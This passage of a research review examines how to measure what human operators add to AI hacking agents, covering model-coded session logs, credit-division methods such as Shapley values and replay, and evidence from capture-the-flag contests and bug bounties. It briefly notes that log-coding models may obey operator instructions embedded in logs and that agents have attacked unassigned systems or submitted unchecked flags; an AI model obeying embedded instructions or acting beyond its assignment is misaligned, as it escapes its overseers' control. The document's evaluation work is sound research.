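Tang and colleagues' coding took about four and a half minutes per message. At that pace, a trial with 97 operators who each send 50 messages would need about 360 hours of coding, not counting the time to read the agents' actions, so researchers will want a model to do much of the coding.

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) describes a reasonable procedure for coding 17,407 chatbot messages with 29 codes. Two researchers independently coded a random 10 percent sample, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across groups of codes. A model then labelled the data, and one person checked another 10 percent sample that oversampled rare and unstable codes. Agreement between the model and the person ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

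Xi and colleagues' check was weaker. GPT-5.2 labelled 48 conversations between players and AI systems, and two reviewers, working together, checked 15 of them and agreed with the model on 12. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 80 percent agreement is about 55 to 93 percent. The model labelled 60 percent of all the conversations "AI-Dependent", and if the reviewers used the four autonomy labels in the same proportions as the model, they would agree with it about 44 percent of the time by chance. The reviewers worked together on conversations that were already labelled, so they may have deferred to the model or to each other.

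A flat 10 percent sample is too small for checking how a model codes rare events. Suppose a model finds 50 rejections among 5,000 operator turns, and 1 percent of the other 4,950 turns contain rejections it missed. The true total is about 100, twice the model's count. People should check all 50 positives and a random sample of the negatives, but a 10 percent sample of 495 negatives would contain only about five of the missed rejections, so the estimate of the total would still be rough.

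Coding errors do the most harm when their rates differ between groups. If operators in two groups each intervene ten times per session, and the model coding the logs misses two interventions per session in one group and four in the other, the results will show a difference that doesn't exist. This could easily happen if one group's logs are longer or more technical. Researchers should therefore measure the model's accuracy separately for each group.

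The human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who didn't know which labels came from people showed no overall preference for human coding of teachers' messages over model coding. In that study, 12 codes suited models better, 15 needed human expertise, and 16 could be handled by models if people reviewed the uncertain cases. In hacking logs, a model can probably recognise that an operator has pasted in a whole challenge, but it may struggle to judge whether the operator realised that the agent was stuck. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) found that running a model several times on the same text helped to identify unstable decisions for people to review.

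A model used to code hacking logs may refuse to read detailed attack steps. Those steps are likely to be most common in successful sessions, so the missing labels would not be random. The logs may also contain an operator's instructions to the agent, which the model could mistake for instructions to itself. Researchers should count refusals by arm and test the coding prompt on logs that contain such instructions. They should also keep the model version fixed, since an update partway through would amount to changing coders.

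### Protecting participants

A complete log can capture passwords, private messages, a person's mistakes, and commands that would be illegal outside the exercise. Researchers can avoid much of this by giving participants a study computer with no personal accounts and recording only that machine. They should also tell participants beforehand who will see the logs, whether an outside company's model will process them, and what happens if someone attacks a system that isn't part of the exercise.

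Tang and colleagues obtained ethical approval and consent, restricted access to the raw data, and anonymised the excerpts they quoted. Removing names may not be enough in a small competition. Their paper gives one player's team size, share of the team's points and competition history, so other competitors might recognise that player from the scoreboard.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves the model's raw reasoning out of its logs, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to record it. Kainan and Hershman want the reasoning included. Trials can usually omit it, because coders need to know what the agent did and what the operator saw. But researchers should keep any reasoning that appeared on the operator's screen, since it may have influenced an approval.

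Sharing logs lets others check the coding, but it increases the risk to participants and could spread working attack methods. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a collection called TraceLab that removes prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release. This protects developers, but nobody could recode an operator's decisions from what remains. Another collection, SWE-chat, keeps full logs but includes only developers who install a logging tool, which biases the sample towards successful sessions. A trial could publish the codebook and the coded events, with times and actors but no message text. It could then let approved researchers read the full logs on a secure computer.

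## Dividing credit between operator and agent

A session log records who typed each command, but not whose decisions produced the result. In Lovelace and colleagues' relay setup, a person ran every command but chose none. In Tang and colleagues' contest, an agent used its whole budget on a display problem, and a person then got it to the flag with three short interventions. Counting commands would give the relay operator nearly all the credit and the person who helped the agent almost none.

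### Activity and effect

An activity share is the proportion of steps or commands that came from one partner. Anthropic, for example, estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. Wu and colleagues recorded the human's share of the steps in HAS-Bench. They also measured how much the agent's success rate changed when a simulated human joined it as an equal partner.

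| Agent and type of task | Human share of steps | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, research | 20% | +53 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, coding | 28% | +26 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, telecoms | 37% | −5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 41% | 0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bargaining | 94% | 0 points |

Some of these rows cover only about 30 tasks, but across all the results Wu and colleagues found that larger gains were not associated with larger human shares. Similarly, among the ten professionals who worked without an agent in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, time spent typing did not correlate with success. Some started a scan and came back later for the results.

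Reading the log to judge which moment mattered is also unreliable. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that, on one standard test, AI judges correctly identified the decisive step of a failed run at most about 14 percent of the time. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one search result at a time, re-ran an agent's search from that step, and found that how useful a document looked did not predict how much its removal mattered.

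Researchers get better evidence by changing something and seeing whether the result changes. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one event, re-run everything after it, and treat the difference in outcome as that event's contribution. Researchers can use the same approach to measure the contribution of the operator or the agent as a whole.

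### Removing one partner

In the invented example, novices alone succeed 5 percent of the time, the agent alone 40 percent, and the two together 60 percent. Removing the operator lowers the success rate by 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, and removing the agent lowers it by 60 − 5 = 55. These losses add up to 75 points, more than the 60 that the pair achieved.

The excess arises because some of the success needs both partners. Their separate rates add up to 45 points, and working together adds another 15. The removal test counts those 15 points twice, since they disappear whichever partner leaves. (Synergy in the same example is 20 points, because it compares the pair with the better partner instead of with the sum of both.)

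An attacker loses 20 points by leaving the agent unattended, and novices lose 55 if nobody will supply them with an agent. Both figures are useful in practice, but they can't serve as shares of one total. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) still uses a removal test for teams of AI agents, because fully dividing credit would take too much computing.

### The Shapley division

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing credit into shares that add up to the total change in success. Each partner's share is the change in success when that partner joins, averaged over every possible order in which the partners could join one at a time.

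| Order of joining | Operator's credit | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, then agent | 5 − 0 = 5 | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Agent, then operator | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Average | 12.5 | 47.5 |

For two partners, the operator's credit is therefore

½ × [P(alone) + P(directed) − P(autonomous)],

and the agent receives the rest. The rule splits the 15 shared points equally, so the operator gets 5 + 7.5 and the agent gets 40 + 7.5. The operator's 12.5 points include the 5 that novices achieve without any AI. Of the 55-point uplift, 47.5 points go to the agent and 7.5 to the novices' work in directing it.

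According to *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the Shapley division is the only one that meets four conditions: the credits sum to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, a partner who adds nothing gets nothing, and credits from separate games can be added together. These conditions are reasonable, but the resulting split also depends on choices that researchers make before calculating it.

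One such choice is the value of a group with no members. *MACIE* (2025) defines a cooperative game so that this value is zero, which is reasonable here because a flag can't be found if nobody looks for it. Another choice is to give equal weight to the two orders in which the operator and agent can join, although in practice the operator nearly always starts the agent.

Credit also depends on which contributors are counted separately. Suppose researchers treat the agent as two contributors, a model and a scaffold. A person with the model but no scaffold has a chat assistant and succeeds 15 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. If neither the model nor the scaffold can achieve anything on its own, and the scaffold without the model doesn't help a person, the credits are about 11.7 points for the operator, 26.7 for the model and 21.7 for the scaffold. The operator's credit is slightly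 lower than when the agent counts as one contributor, although everyone's performance is the same.

The division can also hide differences that matter a great deal.

| Person alone | Agent alone | Together | Loss from removing the operator | Operator's credit | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 60% | 20 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| 25% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| 5% | 70% | 60% | −10 | −2.5 | 62.5 |

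When the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without help, the operator still receives 12.5 points of credit for being able to do some of the job alone. The operator who raised the agent's success rate by 20 points receives the same credit. When the operator lowers the agent's success rate from 70 to 60 percent, the operator's credit is only −2.5 points, even though the success rate fell by 10.

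Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 97 attempts in each of the three arms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12.5 points credited to the operator runs from about 5 to 20.

### Replay from a branch point

Both methods so far describe averages over many sessions. To find out whether one particular intervention mattered, researchers can save the practice machines, the files and the agent's conversation at regular points during a session. They then restore the copy from just before the operator's message and let the agent run to the end many times, with the message in half of the runs and without it in the others. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which branches a physics simulator in this way, points out that when the two branches share an identical past, only the change can explain a difference between them.

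Suppose that the agent finds the flag in 11 of 20 runs with the message and 4 of 20 without it. The success rates are 55 and 20 percent, a difference of 35 points. The standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.143,

and 1.96 times that is about 28 points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 7 to 63 points, so the message probably helped, but perhaps only a little. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 157 runs of each branch.

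The agent succeeded four times without the message, so it sometimes recovers unaided. If the message never turns a success into a failure, then in 7 of every 11 successes after an operator sends it, or about 64 percent, the agent would have failed without it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how often agents recover by themselves. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs of agents doing simulated back-office work, such as issuing refunds, and asked 13 AI models to repair each run by changing a single action. Their software restored the exact state before the chosen step, checked that every recorded result came out identical, made the change, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also restarted runs in the same way but kept the agent's original action. When they restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent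 of the time. Without a placebo, an operator who sent a useless message would seem to have rescued more than a quarter of such runs.

A hacking trial could compare the operator's advice against both no message and a neutral message such as "continue". An agent that had simply stopped might need only the neutral message to resume, in which case the operator's advice deserves no credit.

Researchers could also ask other operators what they would have typed at the same point, which would show whether the original operator did better than a typical person. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a similar method for teams of agents, called C3, which fixes the history before a decision and tries alternative messages from one agent.

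Small differences between interventions can matter. On one failed refund task, seven of Canale and Soulis's models proposed a corrected email at the same step near the end, and the agent then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes with the placebo. Five runs per branch leave a lot to luck, but the example shows that an intervention meant to help can also hurt the agent's performance.

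Replaying a run with one intervention deleted at a time gives misleading results when the interventions depend on each other. The agent in Tang and colleagues' contest may have needed all three interventions. If so, deleting any one of them would have made the agent fail, and each would appear responsible for the whole success. Shah simulated a failure that occurred only if two particular steps both went wrong. Effects measured one step at a time added up to more than the true total. The Shapley division gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero, and the sum was close to the true total of 0.91. Calculating it exactly for three interventions means testing eight combinations, or 160 runs at 20 runs each. Ten interventions have 1,024 combinations, so researchers would have to sample them, as Shah's method does.

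### What researchers cannot replay

Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical input, even at the lowest randomness setting. Shah therefore reports how often a replayed agent repeats its original action instead of claiming an exact reproduction. Repeated runs can average out this variation, but they can't restore a model that its provider has changed or withdrawn. Canale and Soulis note that researchers can fix the version of an open-weight model but not of a hosted one, so anyone using a hosted model should run the replays soon after the session.

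Researchers also can't rewind a real network, because they can't unsend an email or make a defender forget an intrusion. Shah therefore leaves real tools with side effects out of his method. Replay suits practice machines and closed cyber ranges, but it reveals little about attacks in which the operator contributes mainly by talking to an employee or responding to a defender.

The operator is also hard to replay. In the original session, the operator might have helped again half an hour later. If researchers repeat that later message word for word, it may refer to a file the agent has not opened in the new run. If they leave it out, they measure one intervention followed by no further help. New operators could take over from the branch point, but every replay would then cost as much as a session with a participant.

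A successful replay also does not identify the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run. An operator who corrected the refund deserves credit for repairing the run, even though the mistake happened 35 steps earlier.

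### Why operators who help more may look worse

Comparing the sessions in which operators stepped in with the sessions they left alone takes fewer resources than replay, but it is biased because, as explained earlier, operators tend to step in when the agent is stuck. In the following invented results from 200 sessions, operator help raises the chance of success in every situation.

| State of the session | Sessions with help | Success with help | Sessions left alone | Success without help |
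|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 20 | 80% | 80 | 70% |
| Stuck | 80 | 30% | 20 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 40% | 100 | 58% |

Operators' help added 18 points to the success rate of the 100 sessions that received it, even though those sessions succeeded 18 points less often than sessions without help. Of the 100, 40 succeeded. Without help, only 22 would have: 14 of the 20 that were going well and 8 of the 80 that were stuck.

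Comparisons between operators have the same bias. An operator who writes a vague first prompt may leave the agent stuck more often, and so intervene more and succeed less. Counting rescues as credit would create the opposite bias by rewarding operators for fixing problems they caused.

Choosing only failed runs biases the result in the operator's favour, because the agent might have succeeded alone on another attempt. In Tang and colleagues' contest, developers rescued two of the five challenges their agent had failed. If the agent alone had a 27.7 percent chance on each of those five, the rate at which Canale and Soulis's agents recovered, it would have solved at least two of them about 42 percent of the time. That rate comes from different agents and tasks, so this is only an illustration. Failures that look consistent can also be bad luck. Canale and Soulis found three tasks that a stronger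 agent had failed at least twice in three attempts, and on replay it succeeded 60, 80 and 80 percent of the time.

### Randomising when help is allowed

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing stuck sessions only with other stuck sessions. This requires them to define "stuck" from the log, for example as ten minutes without new information about the target. Operators may notice signs of trouble that no such rule captures, so some bias would remain.

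If operators chose only whether to help, an autonomous arm would be enough to remove the selection bias. In the example, the agent working alone would succeed in 40 percent of the 200 sessions. The 100 sessions that operators left alone succeeded 58 percent of the time, so the other 100 would have succeeded 22 percent of the time without help. This assumes that an operator who never steps in has no effect on the agent.

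Real operators choose which messages to send and when. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, observation and ordinary trials, even combined, cannot show what would have happened to people who intended one action if they had taken another. Its remedy is to record each person's intended action first, then randomise the action taken. In a hacking trial, the software would hold the first message an operator sends after the run starts, then deliver or withhold it at random. With success rates of 40 and 22 percent, about 103 sessions in each group would give the usual 80 percent power to detect the difference.

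This design measures the effect of help at the moments operators choose, when it may add more than at an average moment. In the example, helping in all 200 sessions would add 15 points on average, while operators added 18 in the sessions they picked, and the extra 3 points come from knowing when to step in.

Operators may behave differently if they know that their messages can disappear. They might send trivial messages early to use up the random draw. Delaying messages by ten minutes would be less disruptive, but it would measure only the value of getting help sooner. Researchers could also open the message box only during randomly chosen periods, which would measure the value of having help available at those times. Under any of these rules, the control that stops the agent must always work.

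### Differences between operators

An average contribution of 20 points could come from operators who all add about 20, or from a group where half add 40 and half add nothing. Researchers can estimate the spread between operators by fitting the log-odds model described earlier to the directed arm alone, with one term for the task and one for the operator.

Suppose the typical operator succeeds 60 percent of the time and operator effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. An operator one standard deviation above the typical one would succeed about 80 percent of the time, and an operator one standard deviation below would succeed about 36 percent of the time. The agent alone succeeds 40 percent of the time, so the stronger operator raises the success rate by 40 points and the weaker one lowers it by 4. About one operator in ten would succeed more than 84 percent of the time.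 This upper end may matter more than the average for estimating risk, because people who are good at directing agents are more likely to keep doing it.

Each operator must attempt several tasks, or researchers can't separate skill from luck. Someone who solves five out of five was probably lucky as well as skilled, so the statistical model moves the estimate of their skill towards the group average.

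People vary widely at related work. The professionals in the live network study found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities each. In Tang and colleagues' contest, one player earned 60 percent of a three-person team's points. In the question-answering study by Riedl and Weidmann, people gained an average of 29 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 23 from working with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that the estimated benefit was close to zero for people with no measured skill at inferring what others think, though the interval around that estimate was wide. None of these people directed a hacking agent, so it is still unknown how much operators of such agents vary.

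### Hints as a measure of help

Researchers can also measure how much help the agent needs. The study of professionals did this with five levels of hints, called high, medium, low, info and host only. If the agent succeeds after learning only which machine to examine, it didn't know where to look, whereas needing detailed hints shows that it lacked knowledge of the attack.

A larger study could run the agent 20 times at each hint level, starting afresh each time, because giving the same run one hint after another would mix the effect of the hints with the effect of extra time. Suppose success rises from 10 percent with no hint to 50 percent with the machine's name, and only to 60 percent with full detail. Choosing where to look would then account for most of the useful help.

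Researchers could then classify what operators told the agent by the same levels. If naming the right machine adds 40 points but novices rarely name it, they will rarely get that gain.

### Choices made before the session

Humans contribute even to the autonomous arm, for example by choosing the target and goal. Mayoral-Vilches describes XBOW, a supposedly autonomous system, as a team of researchers who use AI to automate part of their work, with people supplying the strategy and supervision.

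Most trials give everyone the same target, so they can't measure skill in choosing one. That skill could matter more than anything an operator does during a session. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of breaking into each of two machines and a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of eight others. It would succeed 26 percent of the time on a machine chosen at random. An operator who recognises the two weak machines and picks one raises that to 90 percent without sending any messages after the run starts. A trial could measure this skill by offering several targets and comparing the agent's success on those chosen by participants, by the agent and at random.

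The Shapley calculation credits the agent with succeeding 40 percent of the time alone. If agents attack only when a person tells them to, one could argue that an agent alone achieves nothing. Replacing the 40 percent with zero gives the operator 32.5 points and the agent 27.5. Zero is not exactly right either, because agents have sometimes attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. Since the result depends on what researchers count as acting alone, the calculation can't decide who is morally or legally responsible.

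### Whether the division matters

Some people would say only the joint result matters. A company whose data has been stolen is harmed equally whether the operator deserves 12.5 points of the credit or 32.5. A developer deciding whether to release an agent mainly needs to know what people can do with it. The directed arm measures this without requiring a way to divide credit.

That is a good argument against treating the Shapley figures as facts about an attack, but a weaker one against measuring the operator's effect, because the same joint result can lead to different predictions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* objects to the usual comparison of people with and without AI, partly because that comparison can't show whether AI replaces a person's ability, adds to it or combines with it to produce something new.

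The first two of the three pairs in the earlier table differ in how well the agent does alone. If the agent succeeds only 40 percent of the time alone, an attacker who leaves many agents unattended succeeds a third less often per attempt, and the supply of capable operators limits how many attacks can run at the full success rate. If it succeeds 60 percent of the time alone, leaving it unattended doesn't lower the success rate, and the limit on attacks is money for computing. Governments might respond to the first situation by watching for skilled operators, but in the second they would have to rely more on access controls and faster patching.

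How the operator contributes also matters for forecasts. An operator who adds 20 points by restarting stalled commands will become unnecessary once someone adds a timer to the scaffold, but one who adds 20 points by recognising which machine holds the valuable data may stay useful for longer. Replays and hints can distinguish these cases, unlike the Shapley division. Trials that report a division of credit should also publish the three success rates behind it, because shares of 12.5 and 47.5 points don't show whether the agent needed its operator.

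## Competitions and bug bounties as evidence about human-agent teams

Few trials can recruit the hundreds of skilled operators needed to measure what people add to an agent. Competitions attract such people without paying them all. More than a thousand teams were active in one event in 2025. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, offer real systems that nobody made vulnerable on purpose. But in both settings people choose whether to use an agent, and organisers often can't see how they use it.

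### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents played the same challenges in separate contests. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents, so the event roughly compares people directing agents with people working without AI. It did not include a group using only a chat assistant or a group of agents working autonomously.

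Hack The Box reports that 73.3 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge (its counts, 87 of 120, give 72.5 percent), against 46 percent of the human-only teams. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two groups is about 18 to 35 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But stronger or keener teams may have chosen to use agents, and the interval doesn't account for that.

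The company published several other figures that measure different things.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 27% against 16% | Solve rates among teams that solved at least one challenge |
| 3.2 times | The AI teams' solve rate divided by the human teams' on each challenge, averaged over the challenges |
| 43% faster | Median solve times among teams that solved each challenge |
| 312% faster | The same, for the top 5% of each field |
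| 12.5% slower | Lower-performing AI teams, a group the company does not define |

The 3.2 figure gives the ratio for every challenge equal weight, so a few challenges that human teams rarely solved can raise it a lot. Suppose 40 percent of AI teams and 20 percent of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4 percent of AI teams and 0.5 percent of human teams solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5. But the average solve rate across the two challenges is 22 percent for AI teams and 10.25 percent for human teams, a ratio of about 2.1.

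Press accounts disagree about speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average, but the report gives them as 43 percent faster across all solving teams, needing about 70 percent as much time. The slower figure may come from the finding about lower-performing teams, which appears in the company's press release and in Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*. Both also describe the speed gain as 1.4 times more "output", although the company measured how long solves took, not how many there were.

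The solve times leave out teams that failed, as the RAND trial's times did. They may also reflect the number of agents as much as their speed. Hack The Box does not specify when the clock started. If it started when the event opened, a team that worked on six challenges at once would look faster on most of them, even if each agent worked no faster than a person.

AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams across all active teams, 2.84 times in the top 25 percent, 2.3 times in the top 10 percent and 1.69 times in the top 5 percent. Hack The Box interprets these tiers as early-career, mid-career and elite staff, but it sorted teams by how they finished, not by experience, and the "early-career" tier includes every active team. The ratio is also limited when human teams do well. If they solve 60 percent of the challenges, even a perfect AI team's solve rate is only 1.67 times theirs.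 An increase from 50 to 84.5 percent is a smaller ratio than an increase from 6 to 19 percent (1.69 against 3.2) but a larger gain in percentage points (34.5 against 13). The falling ratios therefore don't show that agents add less to strong teams.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, which is good evidence that agents of late 2025 had gaps. But comparing the two best teams favours the humans, who had the larger field. If one team in 500 could solve every challenge in either contest, the chance of finding at least one such team would be 85 percent among 958 teams and only 21 percent among 120.

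### Hack The Box's 2026 data

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds figures from its 2026 competition for companies' security teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68 percent) had an account designated for an AI agent, as did 33 of the top 100. In the whole event, 54 teams had 93 such accounts, which made up 2.7 percent of all accounts and earned 4.6 percent of the points.

Hack The Box warns that this does not prove cause and effect. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the agents appeared mostly with the teams that least needed help. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so having an account did not always mean using it. The share of points may understate what AI contributed, because a person may submit a flag that an agent found, or use AI without registering an account for it.

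The company nevertheless presents NeuroGrid as confirming the pattern. NeuroGrid's teams also chose whether to use agents, so it has the same weakness. Some coverage, including ITPro's, mixes NeuroGrid's ratios with the 2026 figures as if they came from one event.

In Hack The Box's annual competition, the median solve time fell from 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two to 15. The company acknowledges that the challenges, entrants and available tools all changed over that period, so the trend can't show how much AI contributed.

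Hack The Box writes these reports for security managers, sells them training, and advises them to train their staff to direct agents. It therefore benefits from finding that agents help and that skilled people still matter. Both findings may be right, but outsiders would need each team's solve records to check them.

### Claude's competition entries

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, most of them designed for people.

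| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western qualifier | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 challenges |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human contest | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western regional | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier | Solved none |
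| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

People helped Claude mostly through preparation. Staff gave it tools, ran several copies in parallel and could try new prompts during an event. In the AI vs Human contest, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late, then went back to moving while it worked. Anthropic calculates that if Claude had started on time, it would have placed 22nd instead of 30th overall, and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams.

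At picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window and discussed them with it. It did much better when it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The switch from chat to an agent may not explain all of the improvement, because the two periods fell at different points in the contest, when different challenges remained. The researcher may also have learned what worked and so improved the later attempts.

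Claude had easier conditions than the students in the two defensive events. The organisers' attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier, and it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras in the regional event. It probably placed higher in both events than it would have under the students' conditions.

Ranks also depend on when they are recorded and which teams are counted. Claude solved 13 of Airbnb's challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, then only two more in two days. For the AI vs Human contest, *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, which runs picoCTF, reports 403 human teams, while Anthropic counts 161 teams in all. Thirtieth place is in the top 8 percent of 403 teams but the top 19 percent of 161.

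picoCTF 2026 shows how quickly such results go out of date. Kearns and colleagues report that the top fifty teams all solved every challenge and tied on points, so only speed separated them. In 2025, the fiftieth team was 1,500 points behind the first. An agent's rank in such a contest can no longer show whether it solves harder problems than people do.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies and ranks the hackers who take part. In June 2025, XBOW's system became the first AI product to top HackerOne's US leaderboard. As mentioned earlier, XBOW staff reviewed the system's nearly 1,060 reports because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, staff also worked at the start of the process, helping to compile the lists of permitted targets and building software to choose the most promising ones. Automated checkers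 tested each finding before the staff review.

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, gave a similar account in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, adding that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. XBOW has not said how many findings its reviewers rejected. Much of the reports' quality came from people if reviewers rejected half the findings, but the system was nearly accurate enough to work alone if they rejected only one in twenty.

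XBOW published the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, meaning accepted as valid but not yet resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative, with no fix required | 209 |
| Not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW's staff | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Companies had therefore accepted 433 reports, about 41 percent of the total. This contradicts XBOW's statement on the same page that companies had confirmed every submission as a real issue. Many of the "informative" reports described types of flaw that a company's rules excluded, so they weren't necessarily technical errors. An operator who read the rules carefully could have avoided submitting some of these reports.

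HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation. A hacker gains 7 points for a report that is triaged or resolved, gains none for an informative one, and loses 5 for one that is not applicable, unless the hacker withdrew it. Extra points depend on the size of the payment, up to 50 per report. By these rules, XBOW's 433 accepted reports earned about 3,031 points before any extras. A specialist who found 40 severe flaws and gained the maximum extra for each would have 2,280.

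Michiel Prins, HackerOne's co-founder, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on a 50-point scale of severity and reach. By XBOW's own count, however, companies rated about a third of its reports from the previous 90 days as high or critical. De Moor said the system cost more to run than it earned. That would discourage a freelance bug hunter, though perhaps not an attacker who expected to gain more from a flaw than a bounty pays.

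Later ranks are hard to compare with XBOW's. On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced that its leaderboard would distinguish individuals from AI-powered collectives. Two weeks later, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had ranked first globally for the second quarter and that XBOW would no longer focus on the leaderboard. The initial screening of reports may also have changed. Elastic, a software company that receives reports through HackerOne, examines only those that HackerOne's AI forwards.

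### Who chooses to use an agent

Teams that adopt agents early may have more money, more free time or more skilled members. NeuroGrid's AI entrants also had to connect an agent to the platform, which probably deterred casual players. Both would make the gain from agents look too large. Organisers can check by comparing the teams' placings in earlier competitions, before any of them had an agent. If the teams that went on to adopt agents were already well ahead, much of the gap in 2026 came from advantages they had before using agents.

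### Hidden AI and hidden experts

"Human-only" teams may use AI undetected. In The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), Prins estimated that nearly all human hackers were using AI in their work. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* acknowledges that some players already use AI. Organisers can disable, allow or require the connection between agents and the company's platform, but disabling it doesn't stop players from using a chatbot in another window.

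Agents look less helpful than they are when teams counted as human-only secretly use them. Suppose that teams without AI solve 10 percent of challenges and teams with agents solve 30 percent. If a quarter of the teams counted as human-only use agents, that group's average rises to 15 percent. The measured gain then falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the ratio of solve rates falls from 3 to 2.

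Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools picoCTF's players used, so they inferred AI use from solve patterns. The median time to first solve on hard challenges ranged from 40 to 340 minutes in the five years before 2026 and fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The solve rate on hard challenges, which rose from 5–7 percent to more than 18 percent, is better evidence about ordinary players, because the time to first solve depends only on the fastest of nearly 3,000 teams.

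They also considered whether easier challenges, leaked answers or stronger entrants could explain the results. They judged the 2026 challenges to be as hard as earlier ones, though this was partly their own assessment. Leaked answers usually cause late bursts of solutions among weaker teams, but these solutions came as soon as the contest opened. Stronger entrants would probably have improved results for both newcomers and returning players, but newcomers did much better while returning players' relative gains shrank. AI is the most plausible cause, though we can't tell from this evidence how many players used it or how.

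Some agents were identifiable because they submitted wrong flags faster than a person could. Several players complained to the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. These signs reveal only careless users, so a count based on them is a minimum.

A better check is to run part of the competition in person, on machines the organisers control, and compare each team's results there with its online results. According to LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, the rules of a competition run by a student team at the Swiss university EPFL, nobody can fully enforce a ban on players' own computers. EPFL reports that the 2026 final brought 80 people in 10 teams to the campus for eight hours under a strict ban on AI. That setting gives a cleaner human baseline, although ten elite teams are too few to represent the wider field.

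"AI" teams may have experts behind them. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry in the agent contest that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags. 0ca reports that the agent needed no manual intervention, but also describes restarting stopped agents and encouraging them to try new approaches. Five challenges came from a phase labelled "human-in-the-loop". The entrant also spread the work over six machines, switched between several models and agents, and regretted trying one of the most successful combinations only on the last day. The score therefore reflects one person's budget and judgment as well as the agents' abilities.

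Organisers could detect this help by requiring full logs, including messages and restarts, and by rerunning each agent afterwards with a fixed prompt and no operator. 0ca published most of the session records, so such a check is partly possible. If the rerun had the same time and budget, the difference between the competition and rerun scores would estimate what the operator added.

### Teams that never play

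In NeuroGrid, 28 percent of the 1,337 registered human-only teams and 23 percent of the 156 registered AI teams never attempted a challenge. Among all registered teams, 33 percent of the human-only teams and 56 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge. Including the inactive teams shrinks the gap in solve rates from about 26 points to 23, so they explain little of it.

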